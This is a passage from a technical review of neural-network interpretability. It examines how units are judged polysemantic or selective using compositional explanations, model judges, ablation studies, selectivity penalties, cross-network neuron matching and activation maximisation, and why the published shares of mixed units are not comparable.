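La Rosa and colleagues labelled each range of a unit's activations using Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method that can also find features that excite a unit only moderately. K-means clustering divides the activations into five ranges, and each range's label combines up to three concepts with "or", "and" or "and not". In ResNet18, unit 455 responded to streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Unit 368 had labels as different as windmill, closet and amusement park.

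La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic. They followed *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), in which Mu and Andreas inspected only the highest activations of 128 units and found 31% polysemantic. The difference suggests that most units respond to unrelated features at lower activations.

However, much of the gap between 31% and 85% may come from the counting rule. La Rosa and colleagues called a unit non-polysemantic only if the labels of all five of its ranges were related. Suppose each range, taken alone, had a 31% chance of an unrelated label, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of units would fail the rule, even though no range was more mixed than the top one. The match with 85% is partly luck, because real ranges are not independent and concepts from two different ranges can also be unrelated to each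 other. But any rule that requires five labels to agree will count more units as polysemantic than a rule based on one label.

The generic labels for the weakest activations, which La Rosa and colleagues call unspecialised, raise another doubt, because counting them as unrelated features would inflate the share of polysemantic units. The search gave 93% of units such a label for their lowest range and 37% for the next range up. Untrained networks got the same kind of label in every range, so the search returns these labels when activations are random. From the third range up, at most 1% of labels were unspecialised, so different labels there, such as windmills and closets, are better evidence that a unit is polysemantic.

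The labels also match the activations only loosely, with an average IoU of 0.09 even in the highest range. La Rosa and colleagues describe their judgement as subjective and the percentages as an indication. Sampling error alone is about ±8 percentage points for the 31% figure and ±6 for the 85% figure.

### Vision-language models as judges

A person can inspect 128 units but not 100,000, so researchers have begun to use models to judge them. They use two main protocols, one absolute and one relative.

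In the absolute protocol, which comes from Dravid and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gives a yes-or-no verdict on each neuron's top 20 images. These images come from a set of 50,000 generated by a diffusion model and balanced over the ImageNet classes. Dravid and colleagues repeated the judging on five separate sets of 100 neurons to see how much the share of single-feature neurons varied.

In their check on held-out pictures, 86.5% of the pictures that the judge predicted would activate a neuron did so, but the judge identified only 69.8% of the pictures that activated it. The judge's descriptions therefore seem to be too narrow more often than too broad. Describing only one feature of a mixed neuron would have this effect, but so would describing a single feature too narrowly.

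Bağcı and colleagues use the relative protocol, with three open models as judges. Each judge sees two grids, each with the nine images that most activate one unit, and chooses the more coherent grid. Each judge sees every pair in both orders to reduce any bias towards one side, and the majority decides. The units came from DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model, and from 11 methods of breaking its units into simpler ones. DINOv2's original units won 43% of their comparisons, while the subunits that Bağcı and colleagues propose won 67%. These comparisons rank the methods but don't measure what share of units is mixed, because the judges must choose one grid even if both are incoherent.

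In one published example, all three judge models preferred a grid of dogs to a grid of assorted pictures, but they disagreed about what the second grid contained. One model apparently identified a picture as solar tubes, while another identified the same picture as a roof and the third as bamboo. The choice between these grids was easy, but in a closer case such an error could lead a model to report a shared feature that isn't there or miss a real one.

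The same study also uses two measures that don't require judges, and their results don't always match the judges' verdicts. One is a coherence score, the average similarity between a unit's top 100 images as DINOv2 represents them. Units from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, won 54% of their comparisons, more than the original units did, but had a lower coherence score (33.0 against 36.2).

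The other measure, SIM@1, measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on all held-out images, not just the top ones. It is a correlation that falls sharply with extra peaks. If a unit responds equally to k of many classes, its correlation with any one of them is about 1/√k, so one peak gives 1, two give 0.71 and ten give 0.32. DINOv2's original units averaged only 0.10, which would imply about a hundred peaks each if extra peaks were the only cause, but noise or a feature missing from the list of concepts also lowers the correlation.

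### Sorting by effect on the answer

All of these methods sort units by what activates them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a stricter condition for calling a neuron polysemantic. Two distinct concepts must each activate it strongly, and changing those activations must alter the model's behaviour for both. A unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars but affects the model's behaviour only for lipstick would not qualify.

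Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, sorted units only by their effect on class probabilities. They linked the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer to StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates pictures of all the ImageNet classes. A linear formula, fitted on 5,000 generated pictures per class, converts the layer's activations into the generator's input. To test a unit, they changed its activation, generated a picture from the result, ran that picture through the classifier and recorded the change in the probability of the original class. They counted a unit as relevant to a class if the average change over 100 pictures exceeded 0.15.

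They tested five dog breeds. Some units were relevant to only one breed, and a few were relevant to several. The unit shared by the most breeds affected all of them except the Border collie, which single units barely influenced. Varying this shared unit changed visible features of the dogs, such as their colour or snout length.

A unit that is relevant to one of five dog breeds may also be relevant to any of the other 995 classes, so "unique to one class" means unique among the classes tested. The new picture also changes the activations of other units, so the measured effect comes from the whole visible change, not from the unit alone. In this layer, a unit's own effect can be calculated directly, because each class score before the softmax is a weighted sum of the units' activations. The effect is the unit's change in activation times its weight for that class.

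### The same four units under each method

The methods can disagree even about units as simple as A to D. Suppose again that a unit's response to each picture equals its mean response to that picture's class, each class has 100 pictures, and the classes are unrelated. Suppose also that the Polysemanticity Index has a working null for S.

| Method | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
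| Half-of-maximum threshold | selective | mixed | mixed or unselective | unselective |
| Polysemanticity Index | at most 0.5 | high | at most 0.5 | high |
| Judge with 20 top images | one feature | several | one feature | several |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | polysemantic | polysemantic | polysemantic | polysemantic |
| Correlation with the best single class | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.52 | undefined |

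Only unit B gets the same type from every method that assigns one. As with the Rafegas index, unit C's top images all come from class 1 and unit D's are a random sample. The two methods based on top images therefore treat unit C like unit A and unit D like unit B. Neither method has a category for unselective units, so an unselective unit looks polysemantic. Checking the profile, or whether the top activations stand out from the rest, would catch this error.

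Clustered Compositional Explanations would classify all four units as polysemantic. It would include unit A because that unit responds weakly to nine unrelated classes, unless the judge dismisses that activation range as unspecialised. The table has no row for sorting by effect, because a unit's effect depends on its outgoing weights, which the profile doesn't contain. Sorting by effect could classify only unit D, whose activation never varies and so can't make the network's output differ between pictures.

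### Why published shares of mixed units are not comparable

The number of top images alone can change the result. If a tenth of a unit's strongest responses go to a second feature, the chance that a random sample of those responses misses that feature is 59% with five images, 39% with nine, 12% with 20 and 0.5% with 50. Even a judge who makes no mistakes would therefore find many more mixed units in the same network with 50 images than with nine.

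A judge's mistakes also change the share of units reported as mixed. If 20% of units are mixed and the judge is right about 85% of units of either kind, it will label 29% as mixed (17% correctly and 12% wrongly). If 80% are mixed, the same judge will label 71% as mixed. These errors pull high and low shares towards each other, so two networks can look more alike than they are. Researchers could measure the error rates by giving the judge grids with a known answer, such as ones that combine the top images of two units with clear and different features.

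The sorting also depends on the choice of network, layer, pictures and labels. Mu and Andreas's 31% and La Rosa and colleagues' 85% come from different limits on formula length (ten concepts and three) as well as different ranges of activations. Dravid and colleagues rank images by a neuron's average activation over all patches, while Bağcı and colleagues use the maximum, which favours small objects.

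Comparisons within one study are safer because the protocol stays the same. Dravid and colleagues recommend reading their figures only as relative trends. Even then, the protocol may suit some groups of units better than others. Gupta and Kumar found higher scores in later layers and concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. But the high-scoring channels in earlier layers responded to textures such as fur and latticework, while those in later layers responded to things such as dog faces and car wheels. Class names describe dogs and cars better than latticework, so Q and D could rise with depth even if the number of features per channel stayed the same.

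## Why networks contain mixed units and whether selective ones matter more

A unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars is hard to describe, but it may still be useful to the network. The best-known explanation for such units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Units can also be mixed when the layer has enough units for every feature.

### Sharing units when features outnumber them

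Suppose a layer has four units and must represent six features. Four units form six different pairs, so each feature can have its own pair. A picture with one of the features produces an activation of 1 in both units of that feature's pair and 0 in the other two units. To detect a feature, the next layer adds the activations of its pair, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 for that feature and 0 for the other five. Each unit belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three features. With 256 units, there would be 32,640 pairs.

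The scheme fails when features occur together. If a picture contains both the feature stored in units 1 and 2 and the one stored in units 3 and 4, all four units are active and the next layer detects all six features. Such interference is uncommon if each feature is rare. Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off for two features stored in a single number, which rises by 1 for one feature and falls by 1 for the other. A ReLU can recover either feature unless both are present, because they then cancel out. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, the expected squared error is 0.0002. Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of 0.01, which is 50 times as large.

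*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats superposition as one of several causes of polysemantic units and examines how the training objective encourages it. In one simple model, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the most important features each get their own dimension, moderately important features share dimensions, and the network does not represent the rest. Sharing helps only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. A feature that is simply present or absent has a kurtosis above 3 if fewer than about 21% of pictures contain it.

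### Mixing with units to spare

Lecomte and colleagues used theory and experiments in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) to show that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. Before training, a network's weights are random, so two features may happen to excite the same unit most. Training can then strengthen both connections instead of assigning the features to separate units. This can result from noise in the activations or from regularisation, an extra term in the training objective that may, for example, favour few active units.

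Such collisions are likely even in a wide layer. If 100 features each started on a randomly chosen unit out of 1,000, about five pairs would share a unit. Separating a pair during training may bring little benefit if one feature raises the unit's value and the other lowers it, because a later ReLU can still separate the two signals as long as the features never occur in the same picture.

A rotated basis can also produce mixed units. Suppose two units have the values (1, 0) for lipstick and (0, 1) for wild boars. Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each unit responds to both features. This loses no information, since the opposite rotation restores the original values. Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition, because the two features' directions are still at right angles.

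*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemantic units, including the one for lipstick and wild boars, to such a change of basis. This is doubtful for that unit, because it belongs to a ResNet50 layer whose activations can't be negative. Two patterns of non-negative activations are at right angles only if no unit is active in both. Lipstick and wild boars both strongly activate this unit, so their patterns aren't at right angles. The argument is weaker if the layer's units have a positive baseline, because one feature can then lower a unit's activation and another can raise it.

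More general evidence also suggests that the basis is not arbitrary. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Network Dissection found that single units match labelled concepts more closely than random directions in the same layer do. If the basis were arbitrary, units should match concepts no better than random directions.

### What would tell the explanations apart

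| Explanation | Are there enough units? | Directions of the mixed features | What should remove the mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | no | overlapping | at least as many units as features |
| Collision at the start of training | yes | usually overlapping | starting each feature on its own unit |
| Rotated basis | yes | at right angles | rotating the activations back |

Researchers can test these predictions in a small network with known features by checking whether mixing persists once there are more units than features. Showing that mixing declines as units are added wouldn't be enough, because collisions also become rarer in a wider layer. In the example with 100 features, going from 1,000 to 10,000 units would cut the expected number of shared pairs from five to 0.5.

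Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained classifier. Finding more recoverable features than units in a layer would be strong evidence of superposition, but a list of what each unit responds to can't show this. Sparse autoencoders can estimate the features, but they may split one feature into several and inflate the count. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. All of the causes could also be present in a single network.

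### Removing one unit at a time

Researchers often study selective units in the hope that these contribute much to the network's performance. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablating units, which means fixing a unit's activation at zero for every picture, and recording the effect on the test loss, a measure of the network's error on new pictures. They then computed the rank correlation between the units' selectivity and the damage caused by ablating them. This correlation is 1 if ranking the units by selectivity and by damage gives the same order, and −1 if it gives opposite orders.

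The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095 in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective channel tended to do less damage. Selective channels were also no more important than others in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Measuring selectivity with mutual information instead of the class selectivity index gave similar results.

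The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in the later ones. Combining layers can also create a negative correlation that is absent within each layer. Early channels were less selective on average, and removing them did more damage, perhaps because all later layers depend on their output. Morcos and colleagues also caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects wheels could be important for many kinds of vehicle without being selective for any one class.

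### Damage to particular classes

Removing a single unit can severely reduce a network's accuracy on a few classes while barely changing its average over all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun and their co-authors removed units from AlexNet networks trained on ImageNet and on a version of Places with 365 scene categories. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered the Places network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the overall figure by about 0.06 points.

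Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points, and more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class when removed. Removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage overall but more damage to the class it affected most, so the two studies' results are compatible. However, Leavitt and Morcos point out that the most damaged class was not always the one that the unit preferred.

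The largest loss among hundreds of classes is partly due to chance, as is the highest of many class means. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network classifies a picture correctly for 5% of pictures, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 test pictures in each of 365 classes, as in Places, the worst class would typically lose about 5 points of accuracy. With ImageNet's 50 pictures in each of 1,000 classes, it would lose about 10. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far larger than these, but a 10-point loss on ImageNet may be due to chance alone.

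Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed units from the last convolutional layer one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. These figures are somewhat too high if the researchers chose the units and measured the drop in accuracy on the same pictures. The experiment shows that a class depends heavily on a few units, but those units need not be selective, because the researchers chose them by how much their removal reduced accuracy.

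*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units matter for most classes, some for specific classes and some not at all. These groups don't necessarily match the types based on activation, because a unit's activation profile doesn't include its outgoing weights.

### Why redundancy limits ablation

Removing one unit reveals little about its importance if other units do the same job. Suppose two units each add 10 to the score for "bus", and the network outputs "bus" whenever the score exceeds 5. Removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so single-unit ablation would make both look unimportant, even though removing both would change the output.

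Some training methods encourage this kind of duplication, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and found that accuracy on the training pictures barely fell until they had removed about the same share of units as dropout had switched off. Amjad and colleagues also found that selective units seemed no more important than others when removed one at a time, but their results from removing many units in succession suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

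Leavitt and Morcos stress that ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units at all, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present. To test whether networks need to learn them, they changed the training.

### Training with a penalty or reward for selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

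loss = −Σ y(c) log ŷ(c) − α × μ_SI.

The sum over classes is the usual cross-entropy, where y(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ(c) is the probability that the network gives to class c. The new term contains μ_SI, the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it, with a stronger effect as the magnitude of α increases.

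They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with 20 random starts for each setting. With α = −1, ResNet18's mean index fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and its test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy got worse once the index fell below about 0.10.

The other two networks didn't improve, but they lost little accuracy. ResNet20's mean index could fall by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. The VGG-like network lost half a point when its index fell by a factor of five. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%.

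An index of s means the highest class mean is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times the average of the others. For ResNet18, the average index of 0.35 is a ratio of about 2.1, and 0.22 is a ratio of 1.6. Most of its units therefore probably had only a mild preference to begin with. The experiment shows that the network can do well with weaker preferences, but it provides less evidence about rare units that respond almost exclusively to one class.

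The network might also have lowered the index without changing much else. It could add a constant to every activation of a unit, which the next layer would subtract, or rotate the activations so that combinations of units remained selective while single units did not. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring added constants, rotations and other reversible linear changes. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, at all but the weakest penalty in ResNet18, so neither change can fully explain the lower index.

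They also searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum generally fell as the penalty increased, which is further evidence that selectivity hadn't merely moved from single units into combinations. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so those layers seem to have kept strongly class-selective combinations even when their single units became less selective.

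### Selectivity in the first epoch

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, by Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), suggests that some selectivity is left over from the start of training, which would help explain why networks have it even if they can do without much of it. In ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, average selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle groups of layers but stayed high in the last group.

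Ranadive and colleagues then removed channels in succession, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle groups, removing selective channels did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was unclear in one group. Random removal did more damage than selective removal at every stage in these groups. In the last group, removing the most selective channels first did more damage than random removal throughout training. By contrast, Morcos and colleagues removed channels one at a time and found no relationship between selectivity and damage in later layers. Redundancy could explain the difference, since several channels may support the same class.

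The effect of the selectivity penalty also depended on its timing. When α was −20 in the early and middle groups from the start, accuracy was significantly lower throughout training. When the penalty began after the first epoch or later, the networks did almost as well as without it. Rewarding selectivity early didn't help. If the penalty ended after a few epochs, the networks recovered slowly, so early selectivity seems to help training but isn't essential.

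A possible reason is that the layers produce very similar representations early in training, when the network behaves almost like a single linear function. Ranadive and colleagues speculate, but haven't established, that later layers then use class information from earlier ones as a crude shortcut.

The penalty may also have discouraged more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos computed it separately for each training batch, and the standard batch for these ResNet-50s had 256 pictures. A random batch of that size would contain about 226 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, most of them with only one picture. If Ranadive and colleagues computed the penalty in the same way, it would have discouraged strong responses to individual pictures, whether or not these reflected a class preference, and this could have caused some of the harm at the start of training.

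### Units that recur across networks

Dravid and colleagues looked for units that independently trained models have in common. They ran the same inputs through two transformers and correlated the activations of every pair of units, one from each model, across all image patches or pieces of text. They called two units Rosetta Neurons if each was the other's closest match. Their vision models came from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, and they paired each with an image-generating diffusion model.

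The number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of units, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 in both vision and language models. A tenfold increase in units therefore gives about three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons, but their share of all units falls to between a third and a half of what it was. The power laws fit almost perfectly, but this is less impressive for the vision models, where each curve is based on only three to five model sizes.

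Two controls suggest that the matching procedure doesn't produce the trend. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. The same was true of trained networks when Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations among the input positions, which left only about 20 to 100 matches. DINOv3 is the one known exception to the trend. Its number of Rosetta Neurons didn't rise steadily with size, which may be because its training includes extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

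The Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the other units became less so. For vision models, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity as the share of units that GPT-5.4 judged to have a single visual feature in their top images. For language models, they compared each unit's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of the similarities. A high value means that the unit mainly affects a few tokens.

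Dravid and colleagues used the activation of one Rosetta Neuron in a language model to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. A unit outside the Rosetta group that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. These single examples show how selective a Rosetta Neuron can be, but not how selective most of them are.

To explain the pattern, Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which features compete for units. The feature ranked r in importance has a weight proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Its isolation, s(r), measures how far it dominates the unit that represents it best. The network maximises

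Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s(r)),

subject to a limit on total isolation that is proportional to the number of units, N. The logarithm means that making an already clean unit even cleaner brings little benefit. In the solution, the most important features get units largely to themselves, and a long tail of less important ones shares the rest. The number of well-isolated features grows as N^(1/β), so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

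This model assumes superposition, so its agreement with the data doesn't show that superposition causes the mixing. Features that landed on the same unit by chance at the start of training would also form different mixtures in different networks, and such units would be hard to match. Matching also favours units with a single feature, because a mixed unit has a close match only if another network has mixed the same features. So the rise in selectivity with model size is more informative than the finding that Rosetta Neurons are more selective than other units.

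These results don't carry over directly to unit types based on class profiles. Dravid and colleagues didn't compute a class selectivity index, and their vision models weren't trained as ImageNet classifiers. A Rosetta Neuron that responds only to stripes would count as single-feature but could still be mixed by class. They also didn't remove the units to test how much the models depended on them, so recurrence across networks isn't evidence of importance.

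But the results give a reason not to assume that a large network has the same share of selective units as a small one. If the trend also holds in classifiers, the recurring, selective units will make up a smaller share of a larger network, even though it has more of them in total.

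## Why one optimised image misdescribes a unit with several response peaks

A class-wise profile describes a unit's responses to existing photographs, whereas activation maximisation creates a new image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Sometimes the result is easy to interpret, as with the image Gale and colleagues reproduce for one AlexNet channel, which looks like a lighthouse. If the unit is mixed, though, the image may leave out most of what the unit responds to or combine unrelated things.

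### How the search works

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. If f(x) is a unit's activation for an image x, the usual aim is to find

x* = argmax [f(x) − R(x)],

which means the image that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. Researchers also call the resulting images feature visualisations.

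Nobody can try every image, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. The search therefore uses gradient ascent. It starts from some image, usually random noise, and calculates how a small change in each number would affect the activation. It then changes all the numbers slightly in the directions that raise the activation, and repeats. Leaving out the penalty, each step is

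x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x,

where ∂f/∂x is the list of slopes, one for each number, and η sets the size of the step. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), who take 1,000 such steps in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that training uses nearly the same procedure. The difference is that training changes the weights, while activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

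Gradient ascent stops making progress at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the score. A higher maximum may exist elsewhere, but the gradient at the current image doesn't indicate whether one does.

### Why the search needs priors

Without a penalty, the search usually produces an image that looks like noise but strongly activates the unit, because many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the activation has a slope of 0.01, up or down, for each of the 150,528 values. Changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction would be almost invisible but would raise the activation by about 15. Zhu and Cangelosi add that following the slopes often produces very fine detail, whereas natural photographs consist mostly of broad, smooth variation.

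Researchers therefore add priors, which build in expectations about what images look like. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has one of 1. Jitter shifts the image by a random amount before each step. A shift of one pixel turns one-pixel stripes into their negative, so if the stripes excite the unit only in one exact position, their effect tends to cancel out over many steps, while larger shapes survive the shift.

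An image generator is a stronger prior. Gale and colleagues used a second network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture, and searched over those numbers instead of the pixels, so the search can reach only pictures the generator can produce. Another approach treats the image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs, and lets the search change only where the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses this prior and maximises the summed activation of several units.

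### Three premises

The case against showing one optimised image for a mixed unit rests on three premises:

1. The unit has several image-space peaks, meaning separate kinds of image at which its response is a local maximum.
2. The search returns one local maximum.
3. A viewer takes the resulting image to show everything that the unit responds to.

If all three premises are true, the viewer's description of the unit is wrong because it is incomplete. However, none of the premises holds for every unit, search and viewer.

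### Omission in a unit with two peaks

A toy unit shows how the argument works when the premises hold. Let a single number x stand for the whole image, with lipstick at −2 and wild boars at 2, and let the unit's activation be

f(x) = 10·exp(−(x+2)²) + 9·exp(−(x−2)²).

The activation is 10 for lipstick, 9 for wild boars and only 0.35 halfway between them. With a step size of 0.05, a search that starts at −1 moves to −1.37, −1.79 and then −1.99, which is practically at the lipstick peak. A search that starts at 1 reaches the wild boar peak. The lowest point between the peaks is at about 0.015, so with small steps the result depends on which side of that point the search starts. Each search finds just one peak, even though the two activations differ by only 10%.

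Repeating the search doesn't necessarily help. If a thousand searches all start between −0.5 and −0.1, they will all produce images of lipstick. Something like this can happen with real networks when searches start from random noise, because images of random noise look very much alike. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Erhan and colleagues found that different random starts usually led to the same final image.

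The prior can also determine which peak appears. Suppose images of lipstick contain more fine detail, so that R is 2 around the left peak and 0 around the right one. The lipstick now scores 8 and the boars still score 9. A researcher who starts searches on both sides and keeps the image with the highest score will choose the boars, although the unit responds more strongly to lipstick.

### Blending when two features fit in one image

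The toy unit has only one number for the whole image, so an image can't contain both things. A real image often can. Let p be the amount of lipstick in an image and q the amount of wild boar, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that their effects add up:

f(p, q) = 10p + 9q.

Lipstick alone gives an activation of 10, a boar alone gives 9, and a boar wearing lipstick gives 19. The search reaches this blend from every starting point because adding more of either feature always raises the activation.

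Blending is a separate failure from omission, and the three premises don't cover it. Among all possible images, this unit has a single peak, the blend. It has two peaks only among images that show one thing at a time, as most photographs of lipstick or boars do. The search has found the true maximum and missed no other peak, but the image is still misleading because it can't show whether the unit responds to lipstick *or* boars, or only to lipstick *and* boars. A second unit with the activation 19pq, which responds only when both features are present, would have the same optimal image and the same maximum of 19. A photograph of lipstick alone can distinguish the two units, because it produces an activation of 10 in the first and 0 in the second.

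The search either omits a feature or blends the features, depending on how much they interfere with each other. Subtracting c × p × q from the score gives a blend a penalty of c. This penalty may come from the unit itself, from a lack of space in the image or from a prior that disfavours strange combinations.

| Penalty for combining the features | Local maxima | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
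| Less than 9 | both features together | a blend |
| Between 9 and 10 | lipstick alone | lipstick |
| More than 10 | lipstick alone and boars alone | one or the other, depending on the start |

Superposition makes blending more likely. A unit that helps represent several features adds up their contributions before the ReLU, so its activation is highest when all are present. Earlier layers can still prevent this if one feature suppresses the signals for another.

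A mixed image can also arise when mixing doesn't raise the activation. Suppose a channel's score is the average over the two halves of an image, and each half behaves like the one-number toy unit. If one half starts near lipstick and the other near boars, the search moves each to its nearest peak, and the average is 9.5. Lipstick in both halves would score 10, but the search doesn't get there because any small change to the boar half lowers the score. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that ordinary searches produce fragments of different kinds of image in this way.

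### Searches that start between two kinds of image

Nguyen and colleagues chose two training photographs of the same class from different groups of similar pictures, and averaged them in varying proportions to make a series of intermediate images. To see what happened when a search began from a mixture, they started one from each intermediate image, looking for an image that strongly activated the class's output unit.

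For the ostrich unit, one photograph showed large heads against a blue sky and the other showed distant birds on a grassy plain. The searches usually ended at one type of scene or the other rather than a hybrid, much as they do for the one-number toy unit. Details such as the number of ostriches changed even when the search began from an unaltered photograph.

Starting near one kind of image didn't guarantee that the search would find it. In a series for the fishing-reel unit, the first two starting images led to a close-up of a reel, and only the third led to a fisherman against water and sky. Searches that started between a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one seemed to produce a whole pepper instead of either. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. Alternatively, whole peppers may be so common in the training pictures that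 steep slopes lead towards them from many starting images. If so, the search could miss a real peak even when it starts from a photograph that belongs to it.

### A turtle with goggles and a yellow dog

Hidden units in the fully connected layers behaved differently. For these units, Nguyen and colleagues started each search from the average of 15 similar photographs that excited the unit. Searches for the underwater unit repeatedly produced what looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, even when the starting photographs showed human faces or cars. For another unit in the same layer, searches starting from a photocopier and from a truck both produced what Nguyen and colleagues call "a yellow dog". Their supplement describes the second unit's image as a dog combined with a bathtub, so it may show both failures, blending two things and leaving out photocopiers and trucks.

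However, the unit may not have separate peaks for photocopiers and trucks. If it had a peak for photocopiers, a search that started close enough to it and took small enough steps would stay there. Photocopiers may share something with the dog image that the search exaggerates. The average of 15 photocopiers is also a blur, which may lie far from any image that strongly excites the unit. Or the first step may have been too large. In the one-number toy unit, a search that starts at 3, on the far slope of the boar peak, lands at −0.31 if the first step size is 0.5, and then climbs to the lipstick peak.

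Searches for convolutional and output units usually stayed closer to their starting images. A single search returns one maximum, but repeated searches reveal several peaks in some layers and not in others.

### When several class peaks share one feature

A unit whose profile has several class peaks may not have several peaks in image space. The underwater unit could be an example. Nguyen and colleagues traced its activation back to the pixels responsible, and the outlines of divers, sharks, a metal bell, human heads and car wheels all seemed to matter. They suggest that the unit may respond to a round outline that vaguely resembles goggles. If so, the image of a turtle with goggles contains the right feature, though a viewer would probably describe it as a turtle.

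For a unit that responds to a feature such as stripes, activation maximisation can work better than a profile. The profile may list zebras and awnings, while the optimised image just shows stripes. Photographs also contain things that accompany the feature without exciting the unit, such as the grass behind a zebra. Optimisation pushes the image towards including grass only if grass raises the activation or the prior favours it. Zhu and Cangelosi say an advantage of optimisation is that it separates the causes of a response from things that only correlate with it.

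*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, notes that optimisation generally gives only one extreme example, while a feature may respond to a wide range of inputs. It addresses this by making the search produce several different images. These images can show separate peaks, but they can also be variations on a single peak.

### Mixed fragments in a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, found blends in a different kind of network, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. They used activation maximisation to optimise the compressed version of the image that the model works with, and compared single channels of one layer with features from a sparse autoencoder. The search required penalties and a suitable initial image, which they made by having the model generate a picture while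 they amplified the channel. Without that image, every channel they tried ended in noise.

Most images for single channels were hard to interpret. Those for channel 25 mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the training pictures that most activated the channel showed dogs, cats and bears. Channel 1214 produced butterfly-like shapes over unrelated backgrounds at one stage of the noise removal, and noise that changed with the random start at two other stages. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call the stages at which a channel is most often among the strongest its "activity peaks". These are peaks in time and don't correspond to separate kinds of image.

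| Channel | Usual high activation | Activation for the optimised image |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 to 5 | 14.3 |
| 1214 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 11.7 |

The optimised images activated the channels about three to five times as strongly as usual. The additive toy unit behaves similarly, giving 19 for the blend and at most 10 for any single feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the search found unnatural maxima of polysemantic channels.

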